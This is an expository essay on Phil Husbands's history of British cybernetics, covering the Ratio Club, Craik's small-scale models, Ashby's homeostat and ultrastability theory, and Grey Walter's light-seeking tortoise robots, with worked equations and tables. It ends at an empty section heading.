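# Phil Husbands on Ashby's homeostat, Grey Walter's tortoises and the British cyberneticians

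## Husbands's history of machine intelligence and the Ratio Club

Phil Husbands is a British researcher in artificial intelligence and robotics who also writes about the history of both fields. His historical work centres on a group of British scientists who, around 1950, tried to understand brains by building machines that adapt to their surroundings. The best known are the psychiatrist Ross Ashby's homeostat, a device that changes its own settings until it is stable, and the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's tortoises, small wheeled robots. Husbands argues that the group anticipated much of later AI. He wrote most of his papers about the group with the roboticist Owen Holland.

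By his own account, Husbands took a physics degree, developed diagnostic systems for British Gas, and joined the University of Sussex in 1989 as a lecturer in AI. There he helped to found evolutionary robotics, in which robot controllers, and sometimes bodies, are designed by artificial selection over many generations. In 1996 he and the neuroscientist Michael O'Shea set up a joint centre for neuroscience and robotics. In *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, Husbands and O'Shea explain that this work grew from the conviction that the relatively simple nervous systems of insects and molluscs are the best place to look for general mechanisms of behaviour, and that robots can borrow what biologists find there. They add that Albert Uttley, one of the 1950 group, later worked at Sussex, and that John Maynard Smith, the university's founding dean of biology, had been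 influenced by Ashby and Alan Turing as a young man. Husbands is therefore writing about his own intellectual ancestors. He knows from practice what their machines could and could not do, but he also has some reason to rate them highly.

The main product of the historical work is *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008), a collection of essays and interviews. In its preface, Husbands, Holland and Wheeler say they emphasize British cybernetic thinkers whom other historians had often overlooked. Husbands's *Selected Publications* also lists later papers with Holland on Warren McCulloch (2012) and on the tortoises (2017). Since 2021 he has written less history: a popular introduction, *Robots: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2021), which covers the subject's past and present, and a 2025 tribute to the Sussex philosopher Margaret Boden.

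The longest chapter of original research in the 2008 book concerns the Ratio Club, a London dining club of 21 scientists interested in cybernetics, which met from 1949 to 1955 and once more in 1958. Nobody kept detailed records of the meetings. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland reconstructed the club's history from the archive of John Bates, the neurologist who ran it, Ashby's journals from 1928 to 1972, and the control engineer John Westcott's notebook from the meetings. They also interviewed the surviving members half a century later. The letters and journals are firm evidence of who proposed what and when, but the members' memories are less reliable. Half of the survivors recalled pronouncing the club's name as Latin, "rat-ee-oh", and the other half as the ordinary English word.

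### Cybernetics and the synthetic method

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. The hope was that a single theory would cover both a gun turret following an aircraft and a hand reaching for a glass.

Much of that theory concerns negative feedback, in which a deviation from a target state produces a correction that reduces it, as in a thermostat. If the correction is proportional to the deviation $e$ and opposite in sign, then $de/dt = -ke$ with $k$ positive, and any disturbance dies away exponentially. If the sign is reversed, the deviation grows until something breaks or reaches a physical limit. A delayed correction can make the system overshoot and oscillate.

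According to Husbands and Holland, many people at the time thought the central hypothesis of cybernetics was that the nervous system is a self-correcting device that relies chiefly on negative feedback. They credit Ashby with first publishing the idea in 1940, and Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow with reaching it independently in 1943. Ashby's publication is important to their case because it gives British cybernetics an independent origin, eight years before Wiener's book.

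The British group also had a characteristic way of working, which Husbands and Holland call, after the psychologist Kenneth Craik, the synthetic method. Members tested ideas about brain or behaviour by building physical devices that embodied them. Several were good at making equipment, often from surplus military parts. Building a device forces the builder to specify every connection. If the device behaves as the theory predicts, the mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour, but only biological evidence can show whether any animal uses it.

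### Kenneth Craik's small-scale models

Craik was a Scot who studied philosophy at Edinburgh and then moved to Cambridge to work on psychology and physiology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) begins his account of thought with its power to predict events. For example, an engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train without building it first. Craik divides this kind of prediction into three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and then translates the result back into the world, by building the bridge or by recognising that the prediction has come true.

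Machines could already model physical processes. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of several frequencies so that their sum follows the rise and fall of the water at a given place. It looks nothing like a tide, but it is a model on Craik's definition because it has a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration. Models are useful because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner Queen Mary used one in a tank.

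Craik hypothesized that brains work like this too. Stimulation of the sense organs sets up patterns of neural activity, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. Two ideas are inconsistent when their patterns can't remain excited together. He thought a nervous system was well suited to modelling because it only has to produce combinations of activity, not new objects that must hold together physically. Someone who tries to extend the series of whole numbers by piling up bricks, for example, is soon limited by the supply of bricks or by how high they can reach. An organism that carries a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best, and "react to future situations before they arise".

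Craik's account contains very little physiology, and he knew it. He called the anatomical evidence scanty and declined to commit himself on how synapses work. He wanted a hypothesis definite enough to be proved wrong. He complained that earlier mechanists had tended to assert their theories instead of following them through to learn where they failed, and that few had drawn up a definite plan of a mechanism that would do the job. That complaint is a fair statement of why one would build the machine. Ashby liked Craik's book but thought its key word too loose. In 1944 he wrote to Craik to recommend the mathematical concept of isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence between two systems that preserves the relations within each. Craik replied with three pages on knowledge and mathematical description.

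Craik died in a cycling accident in Cambridge on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31. He never attended a Ratio Club meeting, but Husbands and Holland treat him as the club's central absent figure. They give strong evidence of his standing among the members. Bates's notes for the first meeting include "No Craik", underlined three times, and Westcott recorded a proposal to call the group the Craik Club. Bates and the psychologist W. E. Hick had worked with Craik on gunnery and tank controls, and after his death they helped to edit his unfinished paper on the human operator. Walter said that wartime conversations with Craik first inspired the tortoises. In a 1947 letter he described the American cyberneticians as thinking along Craik's lines "but with much less sparkle and humour".

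The wider claim that Craik significantly influenced American cybernetics is somewhat overstated. Wiener and McCulloch quoted him with approval, but Wiener's paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow appeared in 1943, the same year as Craik's book, as did McCulloch and Walter Pitts's paper treating nerve cells as logical elements. Craik can hardly have started the American work. It is also not entirely clear how original he was, since Bates wrote in a letter weeks after Craik's death that Uttley had given Craik many of his ideas.

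### A dining club without professors

Bates conceived the club in July 1949, around the time of a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour. On 27 July he wrote to Walter that the subject needed "a closed and limited membership and a post-prandial situation". He had in mind a simple meal, easy chairs, a blackboard, and a speaker who had prepared almost nothing. It would cost five shillings a head, excluding drinks. He knew some fifteen suitable people, all of whom, he wrote, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared".

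Bates later explained this claim, which sounds like a boast, in a draft article of 1952. He wrote that the ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who dealt with engineers during the war, and that Wiener was the first to collect them in one book. Wiener spent three weeks in England in 1947 and had the impression that interest there was about as great and as well informed as in the United States, but that the English had made less progress in unifying the subject. The two accounts are compatible, since most of the ideas were known in Britain but no one had yet put them in one book.

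The first meeting took place on 14 September 1949 in a basement room of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, with McCulloch, a leading American cybernetician, as guest speaker. Bates barred professors because he thought senior people would inhibit argument, and any member who became a professor was supposed to resign. Ashby, then 46, noted in his journal that he did not know how he had got in, unless his "chronically juvenile appearance" had helped. When Ashby later proposed admitting J. Z. Young, a distinguished anatomist, the neuroanatomist D. A. Sholl protested to Bates. Young was Sholl's head of department, and Sholl valued the club as a place where academic status did not arise. Young came to several meetings as a guest but never became a member.

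Bates wanted about half the members to be physiologists and psychologists "with 'electrical leanings'" and half to be communications and electrical people with biological interests. In practice, the brain sciences were better represented. The zoologist John Pringle suggested inviting a mathematician or two to keep the biologists in order. He and the astrophysicist Thomas Gold proposed Turing, and the members accepted him unanimously.

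These people's shared background was largely their war work. Britain did little explicitly biological war research, so the authorities gave biologists some electronics training and sent most of them to work on radar and communications. A biologist with this training could see a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and the theory of how best to extract information from a noisy signal might also apply to the eye or the ear. Engineers working on automatic gun-aiming learned that intelligent behaviour depends on coordinating sensing with action. Radar was the most common wartime training among the club's future members. Husbands and Holland name nine who worked on it and two more, Bates and Hick, who studied visual tracking in gunnery, which together make just over half the club. Turing and the statistician Jack Good had been breaking codes, and most of the rest were doctors.

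In *The origins of British cybernetics*, Holland and Husbands (2011) compare the Ratio Club with the Macy meetings, the American conferences on cybernetics held from 1946 to 1953. The Macy meetings covered psychology and the social sciences and reached a wide public through printed transcripts, while the Ratio Club kept to the brain and published no proceedings, so it could influence others only through its members' later work. Its effect on some members is well documented. Horace Barlow, a doctoral student in 1949 and later a major figure in the science of vision, first encountered Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematical theory of how much a message can convey, when Bates posted him the papers with his invitation to the club. He learned more about it at the meetings, applied it to the nervous system for decades, and told Husbands that he saw much of his later work "as flowing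 from those evening meetings". Husbands and Holland admit that the club's influence on Ashby, who had developed his theories alone for years, is hard to judge.

By late 1951 half or more of the members were missing meetings, mostly those who lived outside London. Fewer, longer sessions helped for a while. After 1955 careers and families took up members' time, and cybernetics had become respectable, which took away some of the fun.

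### The storyline from 1950 to the present

Husbands's *Machine Intelligence*, a short undated essay subtitled "A brief history of machine intelligence from a British perspective", places the club in a longer history that starts with Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. The essay is probably the encyclopedia entry of the same title that he published in 2006. The modern part of the history has three stages.

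In Husbands's account, research on intelligent machines was close to biology around 1950. Walter and Ashby built devices to study adaptive behaviour, Uttley worked on machines that learn from statistics, and Barlow studied real nervous systems. Husbands places Turing in the same stage, though Turing expected the core of a learning machine to be a digital computer. The field changed direction in 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised a long workshop at Dartmouth College under the new name of artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon demonstrated a program there that solved mathematical problems by symbolic reasoning. Programs that manipulate symbols came to dominate the field and, as Husbands puts it, pulled it away from its biologically inspired origins.

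Husbands adds that Dartmouth drew on Craik, and that McCarthy in particular proposed using digital computers to explore Craik's idea of machines with internal models of reality. The funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), supports the claim about Dartmouth better than the claim about McCarthy. Each proposer describes his own plans in it. McCarthy's concern language, and he does not mention Craik. Minsky wants a machine that builds an abstract model of its environment and explores solutions inside it before trying them outside, which is very close to Craik's idea, but he does not mention Craik either. Only Nathaniel Rochester of IBM cites Craik, from whom he takes the idea that thinking means building "little engines inside the brain" that simulate and so predict the environment. If a problem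 is familiar, the engine already predicts correctly. If nobody has been able to solve it, the thinker must keep modifying the engine until its predictions are correct, and Rochester suspected that this search needs some controlled randomness.

The same document does not turn away from biology completely. "Neuron nets" is one of its seven research topics, and Uttley is the first person it names as having worked on them. A later mailing list of people interested in the project includes Ashby and Donald MacKay, another Ratio Club member. So 1956 is a convenient date for a change of emphasis that took longer. Cyberneticians and symbolic programmers could both claim Craik, who wrote that the essential feature of thought is symbolism, but whose symbols could be gear positions or patterns of nerve activity as well as words.

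In the 1960s the United States led the field in both funding and research. Husbands describes a smaller British effort at Edinburgh, where Christopher Longuet-Higgins and David Willshaw kept working on artificial neural networks, systems of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised much British work on machine intelligence, and the government's research council cut funding sharply. Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate in the Edinburgh group during these years and spent time at Sussex before moving to the United States. There he was part of the team that developed back-propagation for networks with several layers, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

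In the third stage of his history, Husbands writes that biologically inspired methods "have swept back to take centre stage" since the late 1980s. He means neural networks and whole artificial creatures that must adapt to a real and unforgiving environment. Such creatures were the subject of his own research.

He wrote this before today's large neural networks arrived, and the two parts of the return have fared very differently. Neural networks have gone well past anything in the essay, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are enormous networks trained with back-propagation. Artificial creatures remain a much smaller field, and the large networks, which have no bodies to protect, learn mainly from stored text and images.

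## Ashby's homeostat and the theory in Design for a Brain

For more than a decade Ross Ashby, director of research at a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, worked mainly on the problem of how a nervous system that nobody designed comes to behave in ways that keep the animal alive. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set aside reflexes such as coughing, because natural selection explains them well enough, and concentrated on learned behaviour. A kitten meeting its first fire may sniff at it, dab at it with a paw or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where it is warm and moves back if the fire flares up. Something in the brain has changed, and Ashby wanted to know why such changes are usually for the better.

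Ashby's example of an engine driver shows why this is hard. The driver must close the throttle at a red light and open it at a green one. A fixed path from eye to arm could manage that. But if the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the bend of the elbow that used to close the throttle now opens it. Whether a nerve cell's activity is right therefore depends on what all the others are doing and where the driver is standing. An artificial brain can't be built by giving each part the correct properties, so Ashby needed a machine that would coordinate its own parts.

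### Adaptation as staying within limits

Ashby began by defining an essential variable as a quantity, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within those limits. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls, adrenaline makes the liver release more, and appetite increases. When it rises, insulin makes the liver take glucose up, and the kidneys excrete some. A cat by the fire regulates its skin temperature by moving. Ashby extended the idea to roofs, windows and car springs, which narrow the range of conditions a human body has to endure.

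The definition does not refer to purposes or to what an observer thinks the animal ought to do, so an experimenter can check by measurement whether it applies. It is less convincing as an account of everything people do, since it does little to explain why a parent runs into a burning house.

It also turns a question about behaviour into one about stability, because an adapted system is one that returns to the safe region after a disturbance. Stability belongs to a whole system and not to its parts, so two stable systems can form an unstable whole when joined, and two unstable ones can form a stable whole. This is the engine driver's problem in mathematical form.

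### Two feedback loops

A system that relies on negative feedback can't repair its own wiring. In Ashby's example, an automatic pilot connected backwards to the ailerons makes each roll worse until the aircraft crashes.

Ashby's remedy is ultrastability, which requires two feedback loops. In the fast loop, which runs all the time, organism and environment act on each other, and the system's parameters determine how strongly and in which direction. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable crosses a limit. A parameter then jumps to a new value, and the fast loop continues under the new setting. If that setting also leads out of bounds, a parameter jumps again, and this repeats until the system reaches a setting that keeps the essential variables within their limits.

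Ashby used the term "step function" for a quantity that stays constant and then changes abruptly. No part of the scheme identifies which parameter is at fault or which way it should change. Settings last only if they are stable, because unstable ones cause their own replacement. Ashby compared this to natural selection. The wires from an ultrastable automatic pilot could therefore safely be joined to the ailerons at random, if the aircraft were high enough to survive the first few attempts.

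### The machine

Ashby finished the homeostat in 1948. Husbands and Holland describe it as having four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angles of the four magnets were the machine's main variables. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and the total current a unit received turned its magnet. Each magnet's movement therefore fed back to it through the others.

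A commutator set the direction of each incoming current and a potentiometer set its strength. With some combinations of settings, the magnets moved to the centre and returned there whenever Ashby pushed one aside, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

For the slow loop, each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and Ashby took the electrical values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved on one position. The switch kept stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The pause between steps was necessary because even a good setting took time to bring the magnet back. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of positions.

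The standard demonstration was to reverse one connection by hand. In one of Ashby's recordings of two interacting units, he controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed his connection, the magnets ran out to their limits, the switch moved one step, and the pair became stable again. That step had happened to reverse unit 2's effect on unit 1, which cancelled his change. When he reversed his connection a second time, stability returned after three steps.

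For a more impressive test, Ashby thought up complications after finishing the machine, so they had played no part in its design. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped to new settings until it settled. When he lifted the fibre off, the system became unstable again, because the new settings were stable only with the fibre in place.

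### A two-unit illustration

A simplified pair of equations, which is an illustration and not Ashby's own model of the circuit, shows why a reversal causes a runaway and why random changes can cure it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the deviations of two magnets:

$$x' = -x + ay, \qquad y' = -y + bx$$

The terms $-x$ and $-y$ represent the pull of each magnet back towards the centre. The operator controls $b$, the effect of the first magnet on the second, and the switch controls $a$, the effect of the second on the first. Solutions grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda = -1 \pm \sqrt{ab}$, so the pair is stable when $ab$ is below 1.

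With $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the product is $-2$, its square root is imaginary, and the magnets swing back and forth with shrinking amplitude until they come to rest. If $b$ changes to $+1$, the product is 2 and one value of $\lambda$ is about $+0.41$. Any small deviation then keeps doubling until a magnet reaches its limit and the switch draws a new value of $a$.

Suppose each draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-2$ and 2. With $b = 1$, every value of $a$ below 1 is stable, so a draw succeeds three times in four. Finding a stable value takes one and a third draws on average, and the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a million.

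### Hick's doubt

In 1947, the psychologist William Hick read some of Ashby's work and wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with the conclusion that a long enough run of random changes must end in a stable arrangement. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof, though he had little doubt that it was true for practical purposes. Husbands and Holland regard the homeostat, completed a year later, as an existence proof that such mechanisms could work.

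That description is right, and Hick's point still holds. A working machine proves only that random changes can end in stability. In the illustration they do so because a fixed share of the possible values is stable and the switch keeps drawing new ones. If the switch could only draw values of $a$ between 1.5 and 2, the search would never end. Building the homeostat could not settle whether a nervous system has enough good settings within reach, which is a question about biology. Husbands and Holland note that by 1952 Ashby was describing the step mechanisms in very general terms, allowing that they could be random but no longer committing himself on the details.

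### What goes wrong with many parts

Ashby gave a whole chapter to the weaknesses of his theory, and argued that some of them supported it. An ultrastable system has no defence against a danger that gives no warning, because nothing crosses a limit until it is too late. Animals have the same trouble with tasteless poisons. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. These shared failures are fairly weak support for the theory, since any system that learns by trial and error from warning signals would fail in the same situations.

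Other differences from a living brain were harder to excuse. The homeostat is either adapted or not, whereas a puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day. If the homeostat adapts to one environment and then to another, it usually has to start from nothing when the first returns, while a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

A single setting can sometimes serve two environments. In the two-unit illustration, any $a$ between $-1$ and 1 is stable with either sign of $b$, so half of all draws work. Ashby got the homeostat to find such a setting by reversing one of its connections from time to time. But the method soon becomes hopeless as environments are added, since, as Ashby put it, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". Suppose that a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that it takes a second on average to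 find a setting that suits one. Finding a setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

Having more parts causes the same difficulty. The homeostat had four units, and Ashby put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at ten billion. He wrote that if people had to wait for one setting to provide all their adult adaptation at once, they would wait forever.

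He replied that not everything has to succeed at once. He compared three arrangements of $N$ variables, each with a chance $p$ of becoming stable in any second. The times below are for $N = 1000$ and $p = 1/2$.

| How the variables reach stability | Average time | With $N = 1000$, $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $1/p^N$ | about $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries |
| One after another | $N/p$ | about 33 minutes |
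| Each independently | of the order of $1/p$ | seconds |

The book prints 8 minutes and half a second for the last two, apparently because Ashby multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. The formula $1/p$ is also not quite right for the independent case, since the slowest of a thousand variables would take about eleven seconds. These errors don't affect the argument, because the gap between the first row and the other two is so large. Ashby's physical analogy was a crystal, which could never form if billions of molecules had to take their places at the same time, but forms easily because each molecule can join those already there.

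Independent parts also deal with the other complaints. A system made of many small ultrastable systems can be partly adapted, and an adaptation in one does not upset the rest. There was some evidence that animals learn in this piecemeal way. G. Parker gave a sea anemone meat and meat-soaked filter paper alternately on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials it rejected the paper, but when Parker moved to the other side, it accepted both again and had to learn afresh.

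However, wholly separate parts can't coordinate, and Ashby set out to explain coordination. A learner driver swerves towards the pavement when changing gear. A skilled driver has made steering and changing gear independent, but still has to combine them at a corner. Ashby therefore wanted a system whose parts are joined at some times and separate at others, which he called multistable. His figures show that independence makes adaptation fast. Most of the difficulty now is in getting a system to discover for itself which of its parts should be independent, and his figures don't show that it can.

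### DAMS, and Turing's offer of a computer

Ashby tried to settle the matter by building another machine, DAMS (the dispersive and multistable system), to show what a mass of randomly connected non-linear components could learn. Husbands and Holland explain that the connections were random because parts of the brain, particularly the cortex, might be wired partly at random. Philip Woodward, a mathematician in the Ratio Club, remembered hearing that the engineering firm asked to make part of DAMS was so puzzled by the order that it telephoned the hospital to check that Ashby was not a patient. Woodward said the story might not be true.

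Ashby demonstrated DAMS to the club in May 1955, after several years' work. It had some interesting statistical properties, but he never developed it far enough to demonstrate his theory fully. So although the homeostat had plainly worked as a demonstration of his basic principle, he never had such a machine for his answer to the scaling problem.

A computer would have made it easier to try out large systems, and Ashby had been offered the use of one. In 1946 he wrote to the National Physical Laboratory to ask whether its planned digital computer, the ACE, could model brain-like mechanisms. The letter reached Alan Turing, who was designing the machine. Turing replied on 20 November that he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in practical computing. He explained that the ACE would be a universal machine, able in principle to imitate any other, so Ashby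 would do better to run his experiments on it than to build special equipment, and he offered to help.

Nothing came of the offer. Turing left the project because the laboratory managed it badly, and a pilot version of the ACE did not run until 1950, two years after the homeostat. Husbands and Holland point out that Ashby was considering simulation before any general-purpose programmable computer existed.

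Turing's advice was sound, and most later work on ultrastability has followed it. But a simulation would have lost some of the surprise that the physical machine allowed. Ashby could lay a glass fibre across two real magnets on impulse, while in a simulation someone has to write the fibre into the program first.

### Robots that see the world reversed

Husbands and Holland see *Design for a Brain* as offering a general theory of adaptive systems. They write that some of Ashby's ideas have been revived in modern AI and in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and machines. Some of the evidence comes from Sussex, Husbands's own university. Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2000 paper *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* set out to bring Ashby's ideas into evolutionary robotics.

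Di Paolo worked with simulated robots that steer towards lights, each controlled by a small neural network. Local changes to a neuron's connections began only when its activity went outside set limits. The neurons' activities were therefore the essential variables, and the changing connections were the slow loop. Di Paolo then used artificial selection to breed robots that, over long runs, approached one light after another and kept their neurons' activity within the limits.

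Next he swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer steer towards the lights. In most cases the swap drove neurons out of bounds, and their connections began to change. After a long period of bad steering, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

The important step happened only "in most cases". A neuron has no information about whether the robot is getting nearer to a light. It could stay within its limits while the robot drove the wrong way, and then nothing would change. Selection had to link neurons staying within their limits to success at the task. Ashby had made the same link by hand when he placed the relay at 45 degrees. Di Paolo called the results preliminary and left several questions open.

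Unlike the homeostat, the robots did not start from random wiring, because evolution had already done much of the searching, and their later changes were local. These differences bear on the scaling problem. It is still unclear how closely any of this resembles what animals do. In lecture slides for Sussex students, Di Paolo (2006) described step functions as one possibility Ashby had proposed, and added that the mechanisms in real organisms remain to be specified.

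Researchers still use the idea. The most concrete recent example is *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which concerns Hopfield networks, neural networks that recall a whole stored pattern from part of it. The model has a fast loop that adjusts the memory within its current structure and a slow loop that changes the structure when the fast loop fails. The slow loop can alter existing structure, add new structure and merge parts that have become redundant. This partly remedies the homeostat's failure to retain earlier adaptations.

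*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends the same two levels for AI agents built on large pretrained models, so that a fixed idea of acceptable conditions does not make them brittle on new tasks. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) applies Ashby's concepts to organisms that have no nervous system. His definition permits this because it depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of.

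The renaissance is real, but it is strongest in artificial life and in theories of simple minds. The main methods of modern AI work differently. Back-propagation calculates its corrections, whereas the homeostat detects only that something has gone wrong and switches to another setting.

### Pickering's homeostat

The sociologist Andrew Pickering values the machine for almost the opposite reason. In *Sketches of Another Future*, a talk based on his history of British cybernetics, Pickering (2010) argues that it matters less as an early step towards AI than as an alternative to the usual kind of science. Physicists assume that the world has a definite structure they can discover and write down. British cybernetics, as he sees it, was about getting along with systems too complex or changeable for anyone to understand fully. He calls the homeostat "ontological theatre", meaning that it acts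 out a view of what the world is like, as a clockwork model of the planets acts out Newton's. Each unit acts on the others without any knowledge of them, and if the result is bad, it reconfigures itself at random.

Pickering traces this idea through work that historians of AI seldom discuss. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, hoped to replace a factory's managers with a pond ecosystem that would adapt to the business as one homeostat adapts to another. Gordon Pask built a machine that turned music into a light show and stopped responding when the performer became repetitive.

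Pickering also writes that Ashby could lock one unit's settings so that the others had to do all the adapting, and that he thought of psychiatry in the same way, with the doctor staying fixed while the patient changed. Ashby imagined a "Blitz therapy" that combined LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks.

The glass fibre is good evidence for Pickering's view of the machine, because the machine coped with a constraint that neither its design nor its settings represented. The view fits Ashby himself less well, because his ambition was a very conventional scientific one. He wrote that he would accept nothing he could not state mathematically, and he wanted to deduce what any adaptive nervous system must contain. In 1970 he and Roger Conant went further and argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out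 that the research descending from that claim and the research descending from *Design for a Brain* seem to have reached different conclusions, since artificial life has produced many agents that apparently manage without an internal model. Pickering acknowledges that his reading is not the standard one, even among cyberneticians, and that there is "a creative element" in it.

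## Grey Walter's tortoises

The homeostat stayed on the bench, and its surroundings were whatever Ashby connected to it. Grey Walter wanted a machine that could move around a room and respond to what was there. He ran the physiology department of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol and was a leading researcher on brain waves, the electrical rhythms that electrodes on the scalp pick up. He saw no prospect of building a model brain with ten billion working parts, so he asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of parts than on how richly they are connected.

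According to Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, Walter calculated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about $10^{300,000}$ ways. This figure follows if each element either acts or does not act on each of the other 999, which gives 999,000 possible connections and $2^{999,000}$ patterns. He thought this would give any creature enough different responses, even if many millions of the patterns were useless or fatal.

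He then considered the other extreme, a brain with two cells, A and B. It would have seven possible modes: neither cell is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other, in which case the behaviour would alternate between two types. But this number counts wiring patterns rather than useful behaviours, and Walter needed a machine to find out what a few connections could do.

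Walter traced the first idea for the tortoises to a wartime talk with Craik, who had come to the institute to use its wave analyser on air gunners' aiming errors. Both men were thinking about goal-seeking missiles and scanning devices, and Walter combined the two ideas in a design for a very simple artificial animal.

Grey Walter and his wife Vivian built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. The philosopher Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that they were made of war surplus and bits of old alarm clocks. They were unreliable and needed frequent attention. In 1951 Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, designed and built six more to a professional standard, and visitors to the Festival of Britain saw three of them that year.

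### Two valves and two motors

A tortoise had three wheels. The drive motor turned the front wheel, and the steering motor rotated the column that held it, always in the same direction. A photocell on top of the column turned with it, so it always faced the way the front wheel was pointing, and a shroud let in light only from that direction. The shell hung from a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope shifted it enough to close a switch. A small headlamp came on whenever the steering motor ran.

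The control circuit had two valves, or vacuum tubes, which Walter treated as two nerve cells. The first amplified the photocell's signal and passed it to the second, which amplified it again. Each valve operated a relay, an electrical switch that controlled the motors. Only strong light could operate the first relay, but moderate light could operate the second because both valves had amplified its signal.

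Walter's published descriptions were too brief to show exactly how the circuit produced each kind of behaviour. Holland found better evidence in the institute's archives, including a circuit diagram for the 1951 machines and operating notes that Walter wrote around 1960. He also spent months looking for a surviving tortoise. According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, he found one in 1995 in the London basement of Walter's son. It was too fragile for long experiments, so Holland's team built two replicas with the help of Warren, who still had some of the transparent shells and was using them to protect garden plants.

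The notes and the diagram give these settings:

| Conditions | Drive motor | Steering motor | Headlamp | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | On | Loops across the floor |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Off | Runs towards the light |
| Strong light | Full speed | Half speed | On | Veers away |
| Contact or steep slope | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | On | Butts, turns and recoils |

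The last row is the best support for Walter's hypothesis. When something pushed the shell aside, the switch connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. The amplifier then became an oscillator, and the two relays opened and closed in turn about once a second. While this lasted, the tortoise could not respond to light. One extra connection between the two valves had produced a new kind of behaviour, the alternation that Walter expected when each cell drives the other.

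### From the dark to the hutch

Walter built the tortoises a hutch containing a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. Suppose a tortoise with a full battery starts in the dark, facing away from the hutch. It rolls slowly forward while its front wheel turns round and round, so it moves in a series of loops. When the photocell sweeps past the lamp, the second relay closes, the steering stops and the drive motor goes to full speed.

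The wheel has usually stopped at an angle, so the tortoise gradually curves away until the light no longer reaches the photocell. Steering then starts again, and the column makes nearly a complete turn before the photocell faces the lamp. With each repetition, the wheel stops a little closer to the right direction.

As the tortoise approaches the lamp, its steering also stops for longer each time, because halving the distance makes the light reaching it four times as bright. A capacitor between the valves passes on sudden changes more strongly than steady signals, so a faint light stops the steering only for a moment. A second, direct connection sustains the response to stronger signals.

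If a box is in the way, the tortoise butts and turns until its shell swings free, then starts responding to light again. It pushes lightweight objects aside, and Walter noticed that it sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall, although no part of its circuit was designed for tidying.

Close to the hutch, the lamp is bright enough to operate the first relay, and the tortoise turns away. As it goes on exploring, its battery runs down, which reduces the amplification until the same lamp no longer operates the first relay. The tortoise then enters the hutch, where the charger stops it from moving until the battery is full. The full battery restores the amplification, so the lamp repels the tortoise and it leaves.

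The tortoise returned to its hutch because of a defect in its amplifier and because Walter had placed the charger behind a lamp of suitable brightness. Someone watching would probably say that it got hungry and went home, but no part of the circuit measures the battery, stores the position of the hutch or distinguishes its lamp from any other. A tortoise with a weak battery would approach a similar lamp with no charger behind it just as readily.

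How the tortoises were supposed to recharge themselves is better established than how well they did it. Holland found two long-exposure photographs that trace Elsie's path into the hutch by the light of a candle on her back, but no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of power on the way. In a 1950 BBC newsreel Elsie heads straight for the hutch, but Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

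### The mirror

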